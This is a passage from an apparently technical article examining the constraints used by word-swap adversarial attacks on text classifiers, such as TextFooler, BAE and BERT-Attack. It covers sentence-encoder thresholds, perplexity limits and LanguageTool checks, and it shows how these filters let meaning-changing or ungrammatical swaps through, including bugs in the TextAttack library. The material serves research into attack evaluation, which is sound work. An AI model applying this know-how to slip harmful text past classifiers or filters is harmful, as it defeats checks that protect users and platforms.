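That is the worst case, since successive swaps are unlikely to turn the vector in exactly the same direction. If each swap turns it at right angles to the turn so far, the cosines multiply, and three swaps give a similarity of 0.878³, or 0.68. Nine swaps, about the number of words that TextFooler changes in an average news report, give 0.31. The actual drift should be smaller, because most swaps will turn the vector less than the threshold allows. The rule against changing the same word twice does not prevent drift, because each swap can change a different word.

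These calculations assume that the attack encodes the whole text. The problem is slightly different if it encodes only a window of words around each swap. Say the motorbike review is part of a longer text, and "romantic" has already become "sappy" when the attack changes "ride". The test then compares "surprisingly sappy ride" with "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and "romantic" appears on neither side. A comparison with the original would count both swaps but still ignore any outside the window.

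The published accounts disagree about which attacks do this:

| Attack | Comparison text according to Chiang and Lee | Comparison text in TextAttack's code |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | The original | The previous text |
| BAE | The previous text | The original |

For BAE, both can be right. Its author says in an email that the experiments compared each text with the one just before the change, and suggests using the original instead, as the code now does. For TextFooler, the code explicitly turns off comparison with the original, which contradicts Chiang and Lee's entry. The library's version of TextFooler therefore does not enforce the formal condition, while its version of BAE uses a stricter test than the one in the experiments.

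### Synonyms, antonyms and random words

Chiang and Lee tested whether the encoder's score separates good swaps from bad ones. They took news reports that TextFooler had successfully attacked and shuffled the list of words it had changed. They then replaced between one and ten of these words, using one type of replacement at a time: right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms, antonyms, other forms of the same word, random frequent words or random rare words. For each number of replacements, they computed the cosine similarity between the altered and original texts, using a 15-word window around the latest swap.

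The scores fell as the number of replacements rose, but not by much. With random frequent words, the average cosine stayed roughly above 0.80 throughout, while attacks often set their thresholds at around 0.85 or lower. The window makes this a little less surprising, because ten replacements scattered over a 39-word report put only about four in any one window. But four unrelated words out of 15 would lower the simplified encoder's cosine to 0.73, so the real encoder's score falls less than simple addition would suggest.

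The antonyms scored about as high as the synonyms, so this measure rates changing "profits rose" to "profits fell" about as highly as changing it to "profits climbed". Synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored the same as synonyms for the right sense, so the encoder made no use of context, which was supposed to be its advantage over word vectors. Other forms of the same word scored highest, so a stricter threshold would tend to remove real synonyms before it removed those forms, as it does with word vectors.

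These are averages, but a threshold applies to individual texts. Chiang and Lee also plotted the full range of scores after one replacement and after eight. The ranges for the different types of replacement overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate valid replacements from invalid ones. When they compared whole texts instead of windows, the scores were even higher and the types were just as hard to tell apart.

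TextFooler's counter-fitted candidates seldom include antonyms, so the encoder rarely has to filter one out. But other substitutions can also change a text's meaning. In one of the TextFooler outputs that Chiang and Lee print, a spaceflight prize of $10 million became one of 10 billion, and a "manned rocket" became a "desolate bomb". In another, "arthritis patients in Singapore" became "bursitis patients in Malaysia". Both reports passed the sentence-encoder test, which applied because they are longer than 15 words.

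The result isn't limited to one older encoder. Chiang and Lee repeated the experiment with all-MiniLM, trained on a billion pairs of texts, and with all-mpnet, then the top-ranked model in a popular library of sentence encoders. Neither could reliably filter out the invalid swaps. Two small models trained on the STS Benchmark itself were better on average at separating antonyms from synonyms. However, one of them, which its publisher has since marked as outdated because of the low quality of its vectors, still had trouble telling right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones. An encoder's general ranking is evidently a poor guide to how well it will work as a constraint.

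None of these models is built on a large language model, though embedding models of that kind have since become common. The experiment does not show how such a model would score the same swaps, and this cannot be inferred from the model's size or general ranking.

### Pairs with the same words

Another way to test an encoder is to give it pairs of texts that people have labelled as paraphrases or non-paraphrases. Morris did this with 1,000 pairs from each of two collections. The first consists of questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site, and the task is to recognise when two users have asked the same thing. The second is PAWS, short for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling, whose non-paraphrases use nearly the same words but differ in meaning. One such pair might be "Is tea healthier than coffee?" and "Is coffee healthier than tea?"

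Morris measured the area under the ROC curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of paraphrases that pass against the share of non-paraphrases that pass. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Collection | Universal Sentence Encoder | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Quora pairs | 0.827 | 0.764 |
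| PAWS | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| Sentences with synonyms or antonyms swapped in | 0.635 | 0.710 |

The Universal Sentence Encoder ranks a paraphrase above a non-paraphrase about five times in six on the Quora pairs, but only about three times in five on PAWS. This is probably because Quora questions with different meanings usually contain different words, a clue that is missing in PAWS. Adding up the vectors of single words would give the tea and coffee questions identical scores, so an encoder can separate them only by using word order.

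Word-swap attacks, like PAWS, leave most of the text unchanged, but they don't rearrange it. Morris therefore built a third collection that looks more like their output. It contains ten altered versions of each of 1,000 short sentences, five with synonyms and five with antonyms, with between 10% and 50% of the words changed. The encoder scored 0.635, barely better than its result on PAWS. This score may slightly understate the encoder's ability, since the replacements came from WordNet and some of the "synonyms" probably had the wrong sense for their sentence.

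BERTScore, the other measure in the table, compares the words of the two texts using vectors that take context into account, instead of compressing each text into one vector. It did better on the two collections where the texts share most of their words, which suggests that compression is part of the problem. But its results of 0.662 and 0.710 are still low, so compression can't be the whole problem.

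### Encoders trained to notice small changes

If an encoder's training makes it insensitive to small changes, different training might help. Chiang and Lee recommend DiffCSE, an encoder designed to detect small differences between sentences, but they do not report testing it as a constraint.

In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) built a sentence encoder to help attacks preserve meaning and tested it in real attacks. They show that the Universal Sentence Encoder gives "This movie is so good" a cosine similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" but 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty", so the sentence with the opposite meaning scores as slightly more similar. They attribute this to learning from context, which causes the same problem with opposites in ordinary word vectors. The Universal Sentence Encoder's training included labelled contradictions,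 but these were evidently not enough to correct the problem.

Their own encoder combines seven small classifiers, each trained on texts that people had labelled for some purpose, such as sentiment, emotion or whether one sentence follows from another. Each classifier turns the text into a vector, and the encoder averages the seven. Training a classifier to separate good reviews from bad ones should help keep "good" and "bad" apart. The combined encoder gives "bad" a cosine of 0.63 and "tasty" 0.95.

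Herel and colleagues then ran TextFooler with each encoder as its sentence-level test. Five people rated how closely 100 successful attacks from each combination matched the original meaning. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how often the attack both fooled the classifier and kept the meaning similar enough for the raters.

| Texts under attack | Universal Sentence Encoder: all successes | Universal Sentence Encoder: successes that readers accept | New encoder: all successes | New encoder: successes that readers accept |
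|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, for offensiveness | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% |
| Tweets, for hate speech | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

The new encoder slightly lowers the overall success rate but greatly raises the share of altered texts that readers accept. On Yelp reviews of businesses, readers accepted 42 of the 100 altered texts, compared with 8 under the Universal Sentence Encoder. They still rejected 58 of the Yelp texts and 31 of the film reviews. The instructions asked whether two texts had a "similar meaning", which is a more lenient standard than having the same meaning.

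Part of the gain may be specific to reviews. The seven classifiers include one trained on the sentiment of film reviews and another on Yelp reviews, so for reviews the test partly amounts to using a second classifier to check whether the label has changed. That is a sensible way to catch cases where a positive review has become negative. There is less reason to expect the encoder to detect "million" becoming "billion" in a news report, since none of the seven tasks obviously depends on such differences.

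Herel and colleagues' failed attempts suggest the same limit. They trained more than 40 classifiers and chose the seven that worked best together on 400 pairs of texts that people had judged for Morris and colleagues. Adding others made the encoder worse. One rejected classifier had learned to distinguish formal English from slang, which doesn't depend on whether a review is positive or negative, and it again placed synonyms and antonyms close together.

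## Tests of grammaticality: perplexity limits and grammar checkers

A replacement word can be close to the original in meaning and still not fit the sentence. TextFooler changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick", which Morris and colleagues cite as an example of broken grammar. Similarity tests usually score another form of the same word, such as "grates" for "grating", higher than a synonym. Some attacks therefore add a separate test of whether the altered text is normal English, using either a language model, which assigns a probability to any text, or a grammar checker like those in word processors.

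### What perplexity measures

A language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, works through a text from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Programs usually add up the natural logarithms instead:

log P(x) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

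This sum tends to fall as a text gets longer, as *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) notes, so it is a poor way to compare a long text with a short one. Perplexity corrects for this by using the average per word:

PPL(x) = exp(−log P(x) / n)

If the words in a four-word text have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, their product is 1 in 10,000, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. On average, each word is as unexpected as one chosen from ten equally likely options. An attack that replaces the last word with one ten times less likely raises the perplexity to 17.8.

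Making one word r times less likely in a text of n words multiplies the perplexity by r^(1/n), if the probabilities of the later words stay the same. Making a word ten times less likely raises perplexity by 78% in a four-word text but by only 1% in a 215-word film review. A limit on perplexity therefore gets weaker as texts get longer, much like a sentence-encoder threshold. A limit that allowed a 10% rise would let a 13-word review become 3.5 times less likely and a 215-word review almost 800 million times less likely.

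### Ranking candidates and capping the fall

Alzantot and colleagues use a language model only to rank candidates. They take up to eight neighbours of a word, put each one into the sentence, and keep the four with the highest scores. There is no minimum score, so four candidates pass even if all eight are bad, and four fail even if all eight are good. One of their successful attacks changed "the one part I considered slightly funny" to "the one part I regarded slightly funny", which is missing an "as". TextAttack's list of attacks describes this filter as "Language Model perplexity", although the filter sets no limit on perplexity. A later version of the attack, from work on certified robustness, uses a different model and instead rejects a word if its log-probability is too far below that of the word it replaces.

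Kuleshov and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, instead limit how much the log-probability of the whole text may change:

|log P(x′) − log P(x)| < γ

"Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems" sets γ, the largest allowed difference in log probability between the original and altered text, to 2 for business reviews and fake news. The altered text can therefore be at most e² (about 7.4) times more or less likely than the original. The limit on increases is meant to keep an ungrammatical review about as ungrammatical as it was. The paper sets no limit for spam, because spam emails were so often malformed that the language model was no use.

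Their language model was also simple, predicting each word from only the two words before it. It can detect an odd sequence of three words but not an error that depends on words further apart. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, discusses sentences like "The students enrolled in the program submit a final project", where the verb has to agree with "students" even though "program" is closer. A model that uses only "the program" to predict the verb would probably give "submits" a higher probability. Some errors stayed within the limit even though they involved only a few neighbouring words. The attack changed "never before has an fbi director" to "never until has an fbi director", and "claim responsibility" to "petition responsibility". Because the limit applies to the total, an attack can also offset an unlikely word with a likely one elsewhere.

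TextAttack's version of this attack keeps the figure of 2 but changes what it limits. It uses GPT-2 to compare only the log-probabilities of the old word and the new one. The swap fails if the new word's log-probability is lower by 2.0 or more, so each new word can be up to 7.4 times less likely than the one it replaces, with no limit on how much more likely it can be. If we ignore any effect on later words, three swaps at the limit make a text about 400 times less likely, and nine make it 66 million times less likely. Under the original paper's formula, the whole text could never become more than 7.4 times less likely, however many words changed.

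TextAttack's code for GPT-2 has several other gaps:

- It scores a word using only the text before it. If an attack changes "the film is" to "the films is", the code checks whether "films" can follow "the", which it can, and never checks whether "is" can follow "films".
- If GPT-2 splits a word into pieces, the code scores only the first piece. If it splits "motorbike" into "motor" and "bike", the score is for "motor".
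- A word with nothing before it always passes.
- When the comparison is with the original text, the code scores every new word after the original's words, even if the attack has already changed some of them. Suppose "The moon emerges" has become "The moons emerges" and the attack now tries "emerge". The code scores "emerge" after "The moon", where it is wrong, and may reject the swap that would repair the sentence.

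Researchers also use the perplexity of whole texts to compare attacks after running them, as *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) does with altered film reviews. An attack could use perplexity as a constraint by rejecting any text that exceeds a fixed limit. But this rule wouldn't compare the altered text with the original, so it could reject a strangely written review even if no words had been changed, and it would accept a fluent text about something else.

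### Grammatical, probable and acceptable

A text can be improbable but still grammatical. The standard example is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence from 1957 by the linguist Noam Chomsky. Nobody had any reason to write it before he did, but English speakers recognise it as grammatical, while they reject the same words in reverse order as ungrammatical.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out how the two properties are related. In their account, a writer has a message m and either expresses it grammatically or makes one or more errors. The chance of each error is a small number ε, and there are K different errors to make at each step. If a text has d errors and only one message is a plausible reading of it, their formulas give approximately

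log P(x) ≈ log P(m) − d · log(K/ε)

The first term reflects how common the message is, and the second is a penalty for errors. A grammatical sentence with a rare message can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical sentence with a common one. For example, GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

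A sentence's log-probability is the sum of two terms, one for how common its message is and one for whether it contains an error. An attack can therefore introduce an error and stay within a limit on the fall in log-probability if it also switches to a more common message. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". The second is ungrammatical, but a good language model might still assign it a higher probability because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia". Replacing "Cordelia" with "he" could therefore pass the limit. In TextAttack, the replacement would pass without being scored, because "Cordelia" is the first word.

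The limit can also reject a swap that preserves both grammar and meaning. Suppose an attack changes "a perfect performance" to "a spotless performance", and "spotless" is 20 times less likely in that position. The log-probability falls by 3.0, so the swap fails a limit of 2.0.

Hu and colleagues defend comparing the probabilities of two sentences when they carry nearly the same message and one contains an error, since the messages' effects on probability then roughly cancel out. They expect single sentences to be hard to sort into grammatical and ungrammatical by probability alone, and their tests on 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences support this. For an attack, the fall in log-probability is therefore a fair measure of grammar only if the swap has kept the message the same, which still has to be shown.

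Linguists also distinguish grammaticality from acceptability, which is how natural a sentence sounds to native speakers. Lappin describes an experiment from 2017 with Jey Han Lau and Alexander Clark, who argued that grammaticality is a theoretical property that no one can observe directly, whereas people can rate acceptability. They collected ratings of sentences in several languages, including some that they had damaged by machine-translating them into another language and back. The ratings varied by degrees instead of falling into two groups. The best of their language models reached a correlation of 0.53 with the average ratings, but only after they corrected its probabilities for sentence length and word frequency. The most successful correction was a score called SLOR:

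SLOR(x) = (log P_m(x) − log P_u(x)) / n

P_m is the probability from the language model, and P_u is the probability from the frequencies of the individual words, ignoring context. If "spotless" is 20 times rarer than "perfect" in general and 20 times less likely in this sentence, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" lowers both logarithms by 3.0 and the score doesn't change. SLOR would therefore remove the penalty for rare words, but neither Alzantot's attack nor Kuleshov's uses it.

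Researchers still use SLOR to study how people read. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) includes it as a control in experiments on comparative illusions, such as the classic "More people have been to Russia than I have". Many readers accept that sentence until they try to work out what it means, so a text can be rated highly acceptable without having a clear meaning.

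Newer models predict people's ratings better. Lappin reports an experiment from 2026 in which log-probabilities from several open models, corrected for length, had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.79 with human ratings. GPT-4o's direct ratings of the sentences had a correlation of 0.89. Attackers could therefore use these models to filter out unnatural sentences better than they could with GPT-2. But the test sentences ranged from well-formed to badly translated, as in the benchmark for sentence encoders, so the correlation is weak evidence that a model can detect one wrong ending.

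TextAttack also offers an acceptability test, which uses a version of BERT trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences from linguistics publications labeled as acceptable or unacceptable. The code counts the acceptable sentences before and after the attack, and the altered text passes if the count has not dropped by more than the user allows. If the user allows a drop of one, every one-sentence review passes. Even if the user allows no drop, any altered version passes when the classifier rejected the original, which could easily happen with a fragment like "A grating, emaciated flick". A longer review can still pass when an attack makes one sentence unacceptable, as long as it makes another acceptable.

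### Human writing is less predictable

A tight limit on perplexity can also reject ordinary human writing. Lappin describes another experiment from 2026, in which people and five AI models wrote stories for the same sequences of film images. The researchers then measured the perplexity of the stories with three of the models, using each model only on human stories and on those by other models. These are the results for the shorter of two sets of instructions:

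| Model that measured perplexity | Human stories | Stories by other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 13.58 | 3.12 to 4.31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.98 | 1.83 to 18.04 |
| InternVL3 | 11.44 | 2.41 to 5.93 |

A perplexity limit of 10, measured with Qwen3-VL, would accept the typical story by another model and reject the typical human one. So an attack that uses a large language model to rewrite a whole human review may well lower its perplexity, and a limit that only restricts increases would then accept the result regardless of its meaning. Kuleshov and colleagues' limit could reject it, because it restricts decreases too.

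### A sentence and its negation

"The film is funny" and "The film is not funny" are both grammatical, so a perfect grammar test would pass both. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) warn in *Elephant in the Room* that changing a single word can greatly affect a text's meaning, readability and correct label, but a grammar test is relevant mainly to readability.

Probability limits don't protect meaning either, because the opposite of a common statement is often just as common. Morris ran an attack that replaced words with their antonyms, subject to the GPT-2 limit of 2.0. It changed "please those who love movies" to "displease those who hate movies". Kuleshov and colleagues found similar cases among their altered news reports, where "republicans backing Trump" became "republicans backing Obama" and "Monday, March 16" became "Thursday, March 16". All of these altered phrases are grammatical.

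### How LanguageTool works

LanguageTool is a free grammar checker that Daniel Naber began as a thesis project in 2003. It splits a text into sentences and words, labels each word with its possible parts of speech, and compares the result with a long list of error patterns. One rule in LanguageTool's *Development Overview* matches "bed" or "bat" directly before "English" or "attitude" and suggests "bad" instead. Another matches "has" or "have" followed by the wrong verb form. Morris and colleagues say that LanguageTool has thousands of rules for English, and that it also uses statistics to find uncommon word sequences and a language model to find commonly confused words.

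According to the overview, the rules describe errors rather than correct sentences. If LanguageTool reports no errors, this only means that nothing in the text matched one of its patterns.

Many rules also depend on part-of-speech labels, which can be ambiguous. LanguageTool's *Developing a Disambiguator* gives a rule that labels a word as a noun if it could be a noun or a verb and follows a word like "the". The rule is sensible for normal English, but an attack may have put a verb there, which the rule would mislabel. LanguageTool did flag "a grates, lanky flick", but as an error of "a" before a plural noun, and one of its suggestions was "a gratis".

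TextAttack's LanguageTool constraint compares the number of errors LanguageTool finds in the original and altered texts. By default, the altered text passes if it has no more errors than the original. The errors don't have to be the same ones, so if the original contains a spelling mistake, an attack can replace the misspelled word, add a grammatical error somewhere else, and still pass.

### What LanguageTool finds and misses

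Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool to check the outputs of two attacks that had run without it, TextFooler and Alzantot's genetic attack. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic attack's. TextFooler's figure was 61% for Yelp reviews and 53% for full-length film reviews, but only 28% for one-sentence film reviews, which have fewer words and so fewer places for errors.

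The fair comparison between the two attacks is on full-length film reviews, the only texts both altered, where the figures are 53% and 32%. Alzantot's language-model ranking may account for some of the difference. But that attack also had a stricter limit on word-vector distance, a cap on the number of changes, and a different target classifier, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the ranking helped.

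Some of the errors are ones that people rarely make. These are three of the types that Morris and colleagues list, with the number of times LanguageTool found each in 3,115 pairs of texts:

| Error | Originals | Altered texts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "to" | 2 | 123 | "want to knew" |
| Missing "are" or "were" before an "-ing" form | 3 | 112 | "we wanting" |
| Wrong verb form after a word like "can't" | 25 | 328 | "can't compares" |

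All three come from using the wrong verb form. LanguageTool caught these, but Chiang and Lee suspected it missed many others. They took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had reported no errors and applied a rule that changes verbs into forms that are always ungrammatical. The rule changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text, and LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors, or about one for every four or five wrong verbs.

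LanguageTool's miss rate for a single swap may be different. Changing several verbs at once could stop a pattern from matching, even if one wrong verb alone would have triggered it. Chiang and Lee also started with texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors, and it may analyse some of them badly.

If LanguageTool misses 78% of wrong verb forms, and the misses are independent, an attack with three wrong forms to try has a 99% chance of getting at least one through. An attack can benefit from a much lower miss rate too, because it can keep trying candidates until one passes.

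### Why strict thresholds lead to wrong endings

Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler that uses LanguageTool as a constraint, and they report that none of its outputs contain new grammatical errors. But they also used LanguageTool to count the errors, so this result was almost guaranteed. Chiang and Lee read the outputs and found that many of the swaps were ungrammatical changes of verb form, like "world oil marketed". Removing LanguageTool raised the attack's success rate on one-sentence film reviews only from 10.6% to 11.6%, but given Chiang and Lee's finding, this small rise is weak evidence that the strict similarity thresholds had left few ungrammatical swaps to catch.

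The similarity thresholds contribute to these errors. Chiang and Lee found that other forms of a word outnumber synonyms with the right sense by seven to one among its counter-fitted neighbours. Raising the threshold tends to remove the synonyms first. The part-of-speech test does little to prevent these errors, because it lets nouns and verbs replace each other and may not distinguish "know" from "knew".

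The remaining check is LanguageTool. If it caught other forms at the rate in Chiang and Lee's check, more than five would still remain for every right-sense synonym, even if no synonyms had been lost. This is a rough estimate, since some of the other forms aren't verbs and some are grammatical in context. But the attack picks whichever remaining candidate lowers the classifier's score the most, so the estimate shows why a stricter attack can end up making more of its changes to word endings.

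A language-model limit might catch some of the errors that LanguageTool misses. After "want to", "knew" should be far more than 7.4 times less likely than "know", so a limit of 7.4 times would reject the swap. But TextAttack's version ignores the words after a swap, so it could still let "the film is" become "the films is".

A sentence can stay grammatical when a word's ending changes. When Morris and colleagues' attack changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", the meaning stayed nearly the same, but BERT's label changed from negative to positive. Wrong endings can also be worth testing. Morpheus, an attack on translation systems in TextAttack's list, changes only inflections, and the title of the paper that introduced it describes this as a way of combating linguistic discrimination. Many people who speak English as a second language write sentences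 with wrong endings, so a system that fails on them has a real weakness. But that failure is weak evidence of how the system handles grammatical paraphrases, which an attack with a grammar constraint is supposed to test.

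## Why the same threshold means different things in different papers

Two attacks can both use a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.8 and still accept very different texts. The score depends on the encoder that produces the vectors, the formula that compares them, how much of each text the encoder receives, and whether the attack compares a new text with the original or with the version from the previous step. Papers often omit some of these details, and the released code sometimes differs from the paper's description.

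### The settings side by side

The table below covers nine attacks, most of them mentioned earlier. TFAdjusted is Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler. A2T, from Yoo and Qi's *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), is meant to be fast enough to produce new examples while a model is training. TextBugger can misspell words as well as replace them, and CLARE uses a language model to fill gaps in a text. The entries for TextBugger and CLARE come from *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) and give only the types of test.

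USE stands for the Universal Sentence Encoder, all limits are minimum cosines, and an asterisk marks an entry on which the sources conflict.

| Attack | Sentence encoder and limit | Text it encodes | Compared with | Word-level and grammar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | None | – | – | Word vectors 0.75*; stopwords; language model ranks candidates; cap of 20% or 25% of words |
| PWWS | None | – | – | None* |
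| TextBugger | Some limit on sentence similarity | | | Stopwords |
| CLARE | Some limit on sentence similarity | | | Stopwords |
| TextFooler | USE, 0.878 | 15-word window | Previous text* | Word vectors 0.5*; part of speech; stopwords |
| BERT-Attack | USE, 0.2 | Whole text | Original | Stopwords; cap of 40% of words |
| BAE | USE, 0.936* | 15-word window | Original* | Part of speech; stopwords |
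| A2T | DistilBERT, 0.9* | Whole text | Original | Word vectors 0.8; part of speech; stopwords; cap of 10% of words |
| TFAdjusted | BERT*, 0.98 | Whole text | Original | Word vectors 0.9; part of speech; stopwords; LanguageTool |

The sources conflict on six of the nine attacks:

- The genetic attack's 0.75 becomes 0.875 if its authors' limit applies to the distance between word vectors instead of the squared distance.
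- *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* lists no constraints for PWWS, but Zhan and colleagues list a stopword rule.
- Jin and colleagues contradict themselves about TextFooler. Their prose describes a comparison with the original text, while their pseudocode compares each new text with the current one, as TextAttack's version does. They also give 0.7 as the word-vector limit. TextAttack's programmers settled on 0.5 after analysing the released code and checking some of its results.
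- BAE's authors compared each text with the previous one, and their sentence limit has at least three possible readings.
- Zhan and colleagues leave A2T off their list of attacks that limit sentence similarity, although Yoo and Qi give the limit as 0.9.
- Chiang and Lee name USE as TFAdjusted's encoder, but Morris and colleagues used a version of BERT trained to score similarity.

The limits in the table are hard to compare, even where the sources agree. TFAdjusted's 0.98 and A2T's 0.9 apply to scores from different encoders, and the distribution of scores varies between encoders. For example, Herel and colleagues' swap of "good" for "bad" scored 0.90 with USE and 0.63 with their own encoder, so a limit of 0.8 would accept the swap with USE but reject it with their encoder.

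### How 0.5 became 0.878

Jin and colleagues' paper gives no value for TextFooler's sentence-similarity threshold. The released code uses 0.5, but TextAttack's programmers found a mistake in its formula for angular similarity, which doesn't divide the angle by π. The code's score is therefore 1 − θ, where θ is the angle in radians, which is −2.14 for opposite vectors.

The limit therefore works out like this:

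1 − θ ≥ 0.5, so θ ≤ 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees

angular similarity ≥ 1 − 0.5/π = 0.841

cosine ≥ cos(0.5) = 0.878

TextFooler's threshold can be written as 0.5, 0.841 or 0.878. All three express the same limit, so papers that report different numbers may be describing the same test.

Omitting the division by π made TextFooler stricter. With the division, a limit of 0.5 would have allowed any angle up to 90 degrees, where the cosine is 0. If the 0.5 had been an ordinary cosine, the measure Jin and colleagues describe in their paper, the limit would have been 60 degrees. A user of the TextFooler code asked on GitHub whether its developers had fixed the threshold problem. Fixing the formula without raising the 0.5 would make the attack far more permissive.

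The same uncertainty affects the similarity scores in the paper's results. Jin and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.57 between original news reports and the versions that fooled BERT. If that is a cosine, the angle is 55 degrees. If it came from the formula without π, the angle is 0.43 radians, or 25 degrees, and the cosine is 0.91. Readers need to know which formula produced the 0.57 before they can compare it with another paper's average.

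### Four readings of BAE's 0.8

BAE's authors describe their limit as a threshold of 0.8 on cosine similarity. Taken literally, this allows an angle of up to 36.9 degrees. But their code grew out of TextFooler's, and TextAttack's programmers concluded that BAE's formula also lacked the π. In that case the limit in the original experiments was

1 − θ ≥ 0.8, so θ ≤ 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees

which is a cosine of at least 0.980.

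To reproduce this limit, the programmers converted it to an angular similarity, 1 − 0.2/π = 0.936. But the code mistakenly passes 0.936 to the encoder test with the measure set to "cosine", which allows an angle of 20.6 degrees. TextAttack's BAE therefore allows almost twice the angle its programmers intended, though still much less than the 36.9 degrees in the paper's description.

The last column of this table shows how much the readings differ. It gives the number of words in a 15-word window that an attack could replace with unrelated ones and still pass, using the simplified encoder that only adds up word vectors.

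| Limit | Reading | Largest angle | Cosine | Unrelated words that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, 0.5 | Angular similarity | 90° | 0 | 15 |
| TextFooler, 0.5 | Cosine | 60° | 0.5 | 7 |
| TextFooler, 0.5 | Released code, without π | 28.6° | 0.878 | 1 |
| BAE, 0.8 | Cosine, as its authors describe it | 36.9° | 0.800 | 3 |
| BAE, 0.8 | Angular similarity | 36.0° | 0.809 | 2 |
| BAE, 0.8 | Inherited code, without π | 11.5° | 0.980 | 0 |
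| BAE, 0.8 | TextAttack's 0.936, used as a cosine | 20.6° | 0.936 | 0 |

The two zeros come from different limits, and the inherited code's limit is stricter than TextAttack's. In the simplified encoder, replacing one word with an unrelated word gives a cosine of 0.933, just below TextAttack's limit. The inherited code accepts even a single replacement only if the new word's vector has a cosine of about 0.7 or more with the old word's vector. Real encoders will give other numbers, but the order of the limits from loose to strict stays the same because it depends only on the angles.

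Confusing cosine similarity with angular similarity is easy to miss at some thresholds. Both are about 0.79 for angles of about 38 degrees, so a threshold of 0.8 means nearly the same thing on either scale. TextAttack's default is 0.8. Its *Sentence Encoder Class* applies this threshold to cosine similarity unless the user chooses otherwise, while its code for USE applies it to angular similarity. The resulting angle limits differ by less than one degree at 0.8, but by nine degrees at 0.936.

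OpenAttack, another library of attacks, copies the 0.936 threshold into its version of BAE, along with TextAttack's explanation of the missing π, but it encodes the whole text instead of a window. If its score is also a cosine, the simplified encoder would let an attack put two unrelated words into a 39-word news report and 13 into a 215-word film review, whereas TextAttack's version would allow none within a window.

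OpenAttack's BAE is stricter in other respects. It rejects a replacement if the part-of-speech tag of any word in the text changes, whereas TextAttack checks only the replaced word and lets nouns and verbs replace each other. OpenAttack also abandons the attack once it has changed more than about 20% of the words. So two researchers who both report running BAE with a threshold of 0.936 may have run different attacks if they used different libraries.

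### What the settings do to success rates

BERT-Attack and BAE both use BERT to suggest replacements, 48 per word in BERT-Attack and 50 in BAE, and both check the result with USE. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues ran TextAttack's versions of both against a BERT model that sorts news reports by topic. BERT-Attack succeeded on 79.43% of the reports and BAE on 14.27%. On short Yelp reviews, the figures were 93.47% and 31.50%.

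The obvious explanation is that the sentence limits differ, since BERT-Attack requires a cosine of at least 0.2 and BAE requires at least 0.936. A limit of 0.2 allows angles up to 78 degrees, which is hardly a restriction. BERT-Attack may change at most 40% of the words, and in the simplified encoder, replacing 40% of a text with unrelated words still gives a cosine of 0.6. In that encoder, a limit of 0.2 would never reject a text that the 40% cap allows.

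BAE and BERT-Attack differ in more than the sentence limit. BAE has a part-of-speech test that BERT-Attack lacks, and it encodes a window instead of the whole text. The two attacks may also get candidates from BERT in different ways. Chiang and Lee describe BERT-Attack as hiding the original word from BERT and BAE as leaving it visible, but the passage from the BAE paper that TextAttack quotes describes hiding it. The 65-point gap on news reports therefore measures the combined effect of the settings, not the effect of the threshold alone.

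Hauser and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They required each replacement word's vector to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word's vector and left the rest of each attack alone. TextFooler already had this rule, so its results did not change.

| Attack | News reports, own settings | News reports, word limit added | Yelp reviews, own settings | Yelp reviews, word limit added |
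|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.99% | 84.99% | 90.47% | 90.47% |
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 92.23% | 33.26% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 93.47% | 49.53% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% | 31.50% | 0.41% |

On Yelp reviews, TextFooler ranks third when each attack uses its own settings, slightly behind PWWS and BERT-Attack. When all four attacks use the same word-similarity limit, it leads by 41 points. A researcher could therefore make any of these three attacks look strongest by choosing the constraints. The shared limit also favors TextFooler, which draws its candidate words from the same vectors that the similarity test uses.

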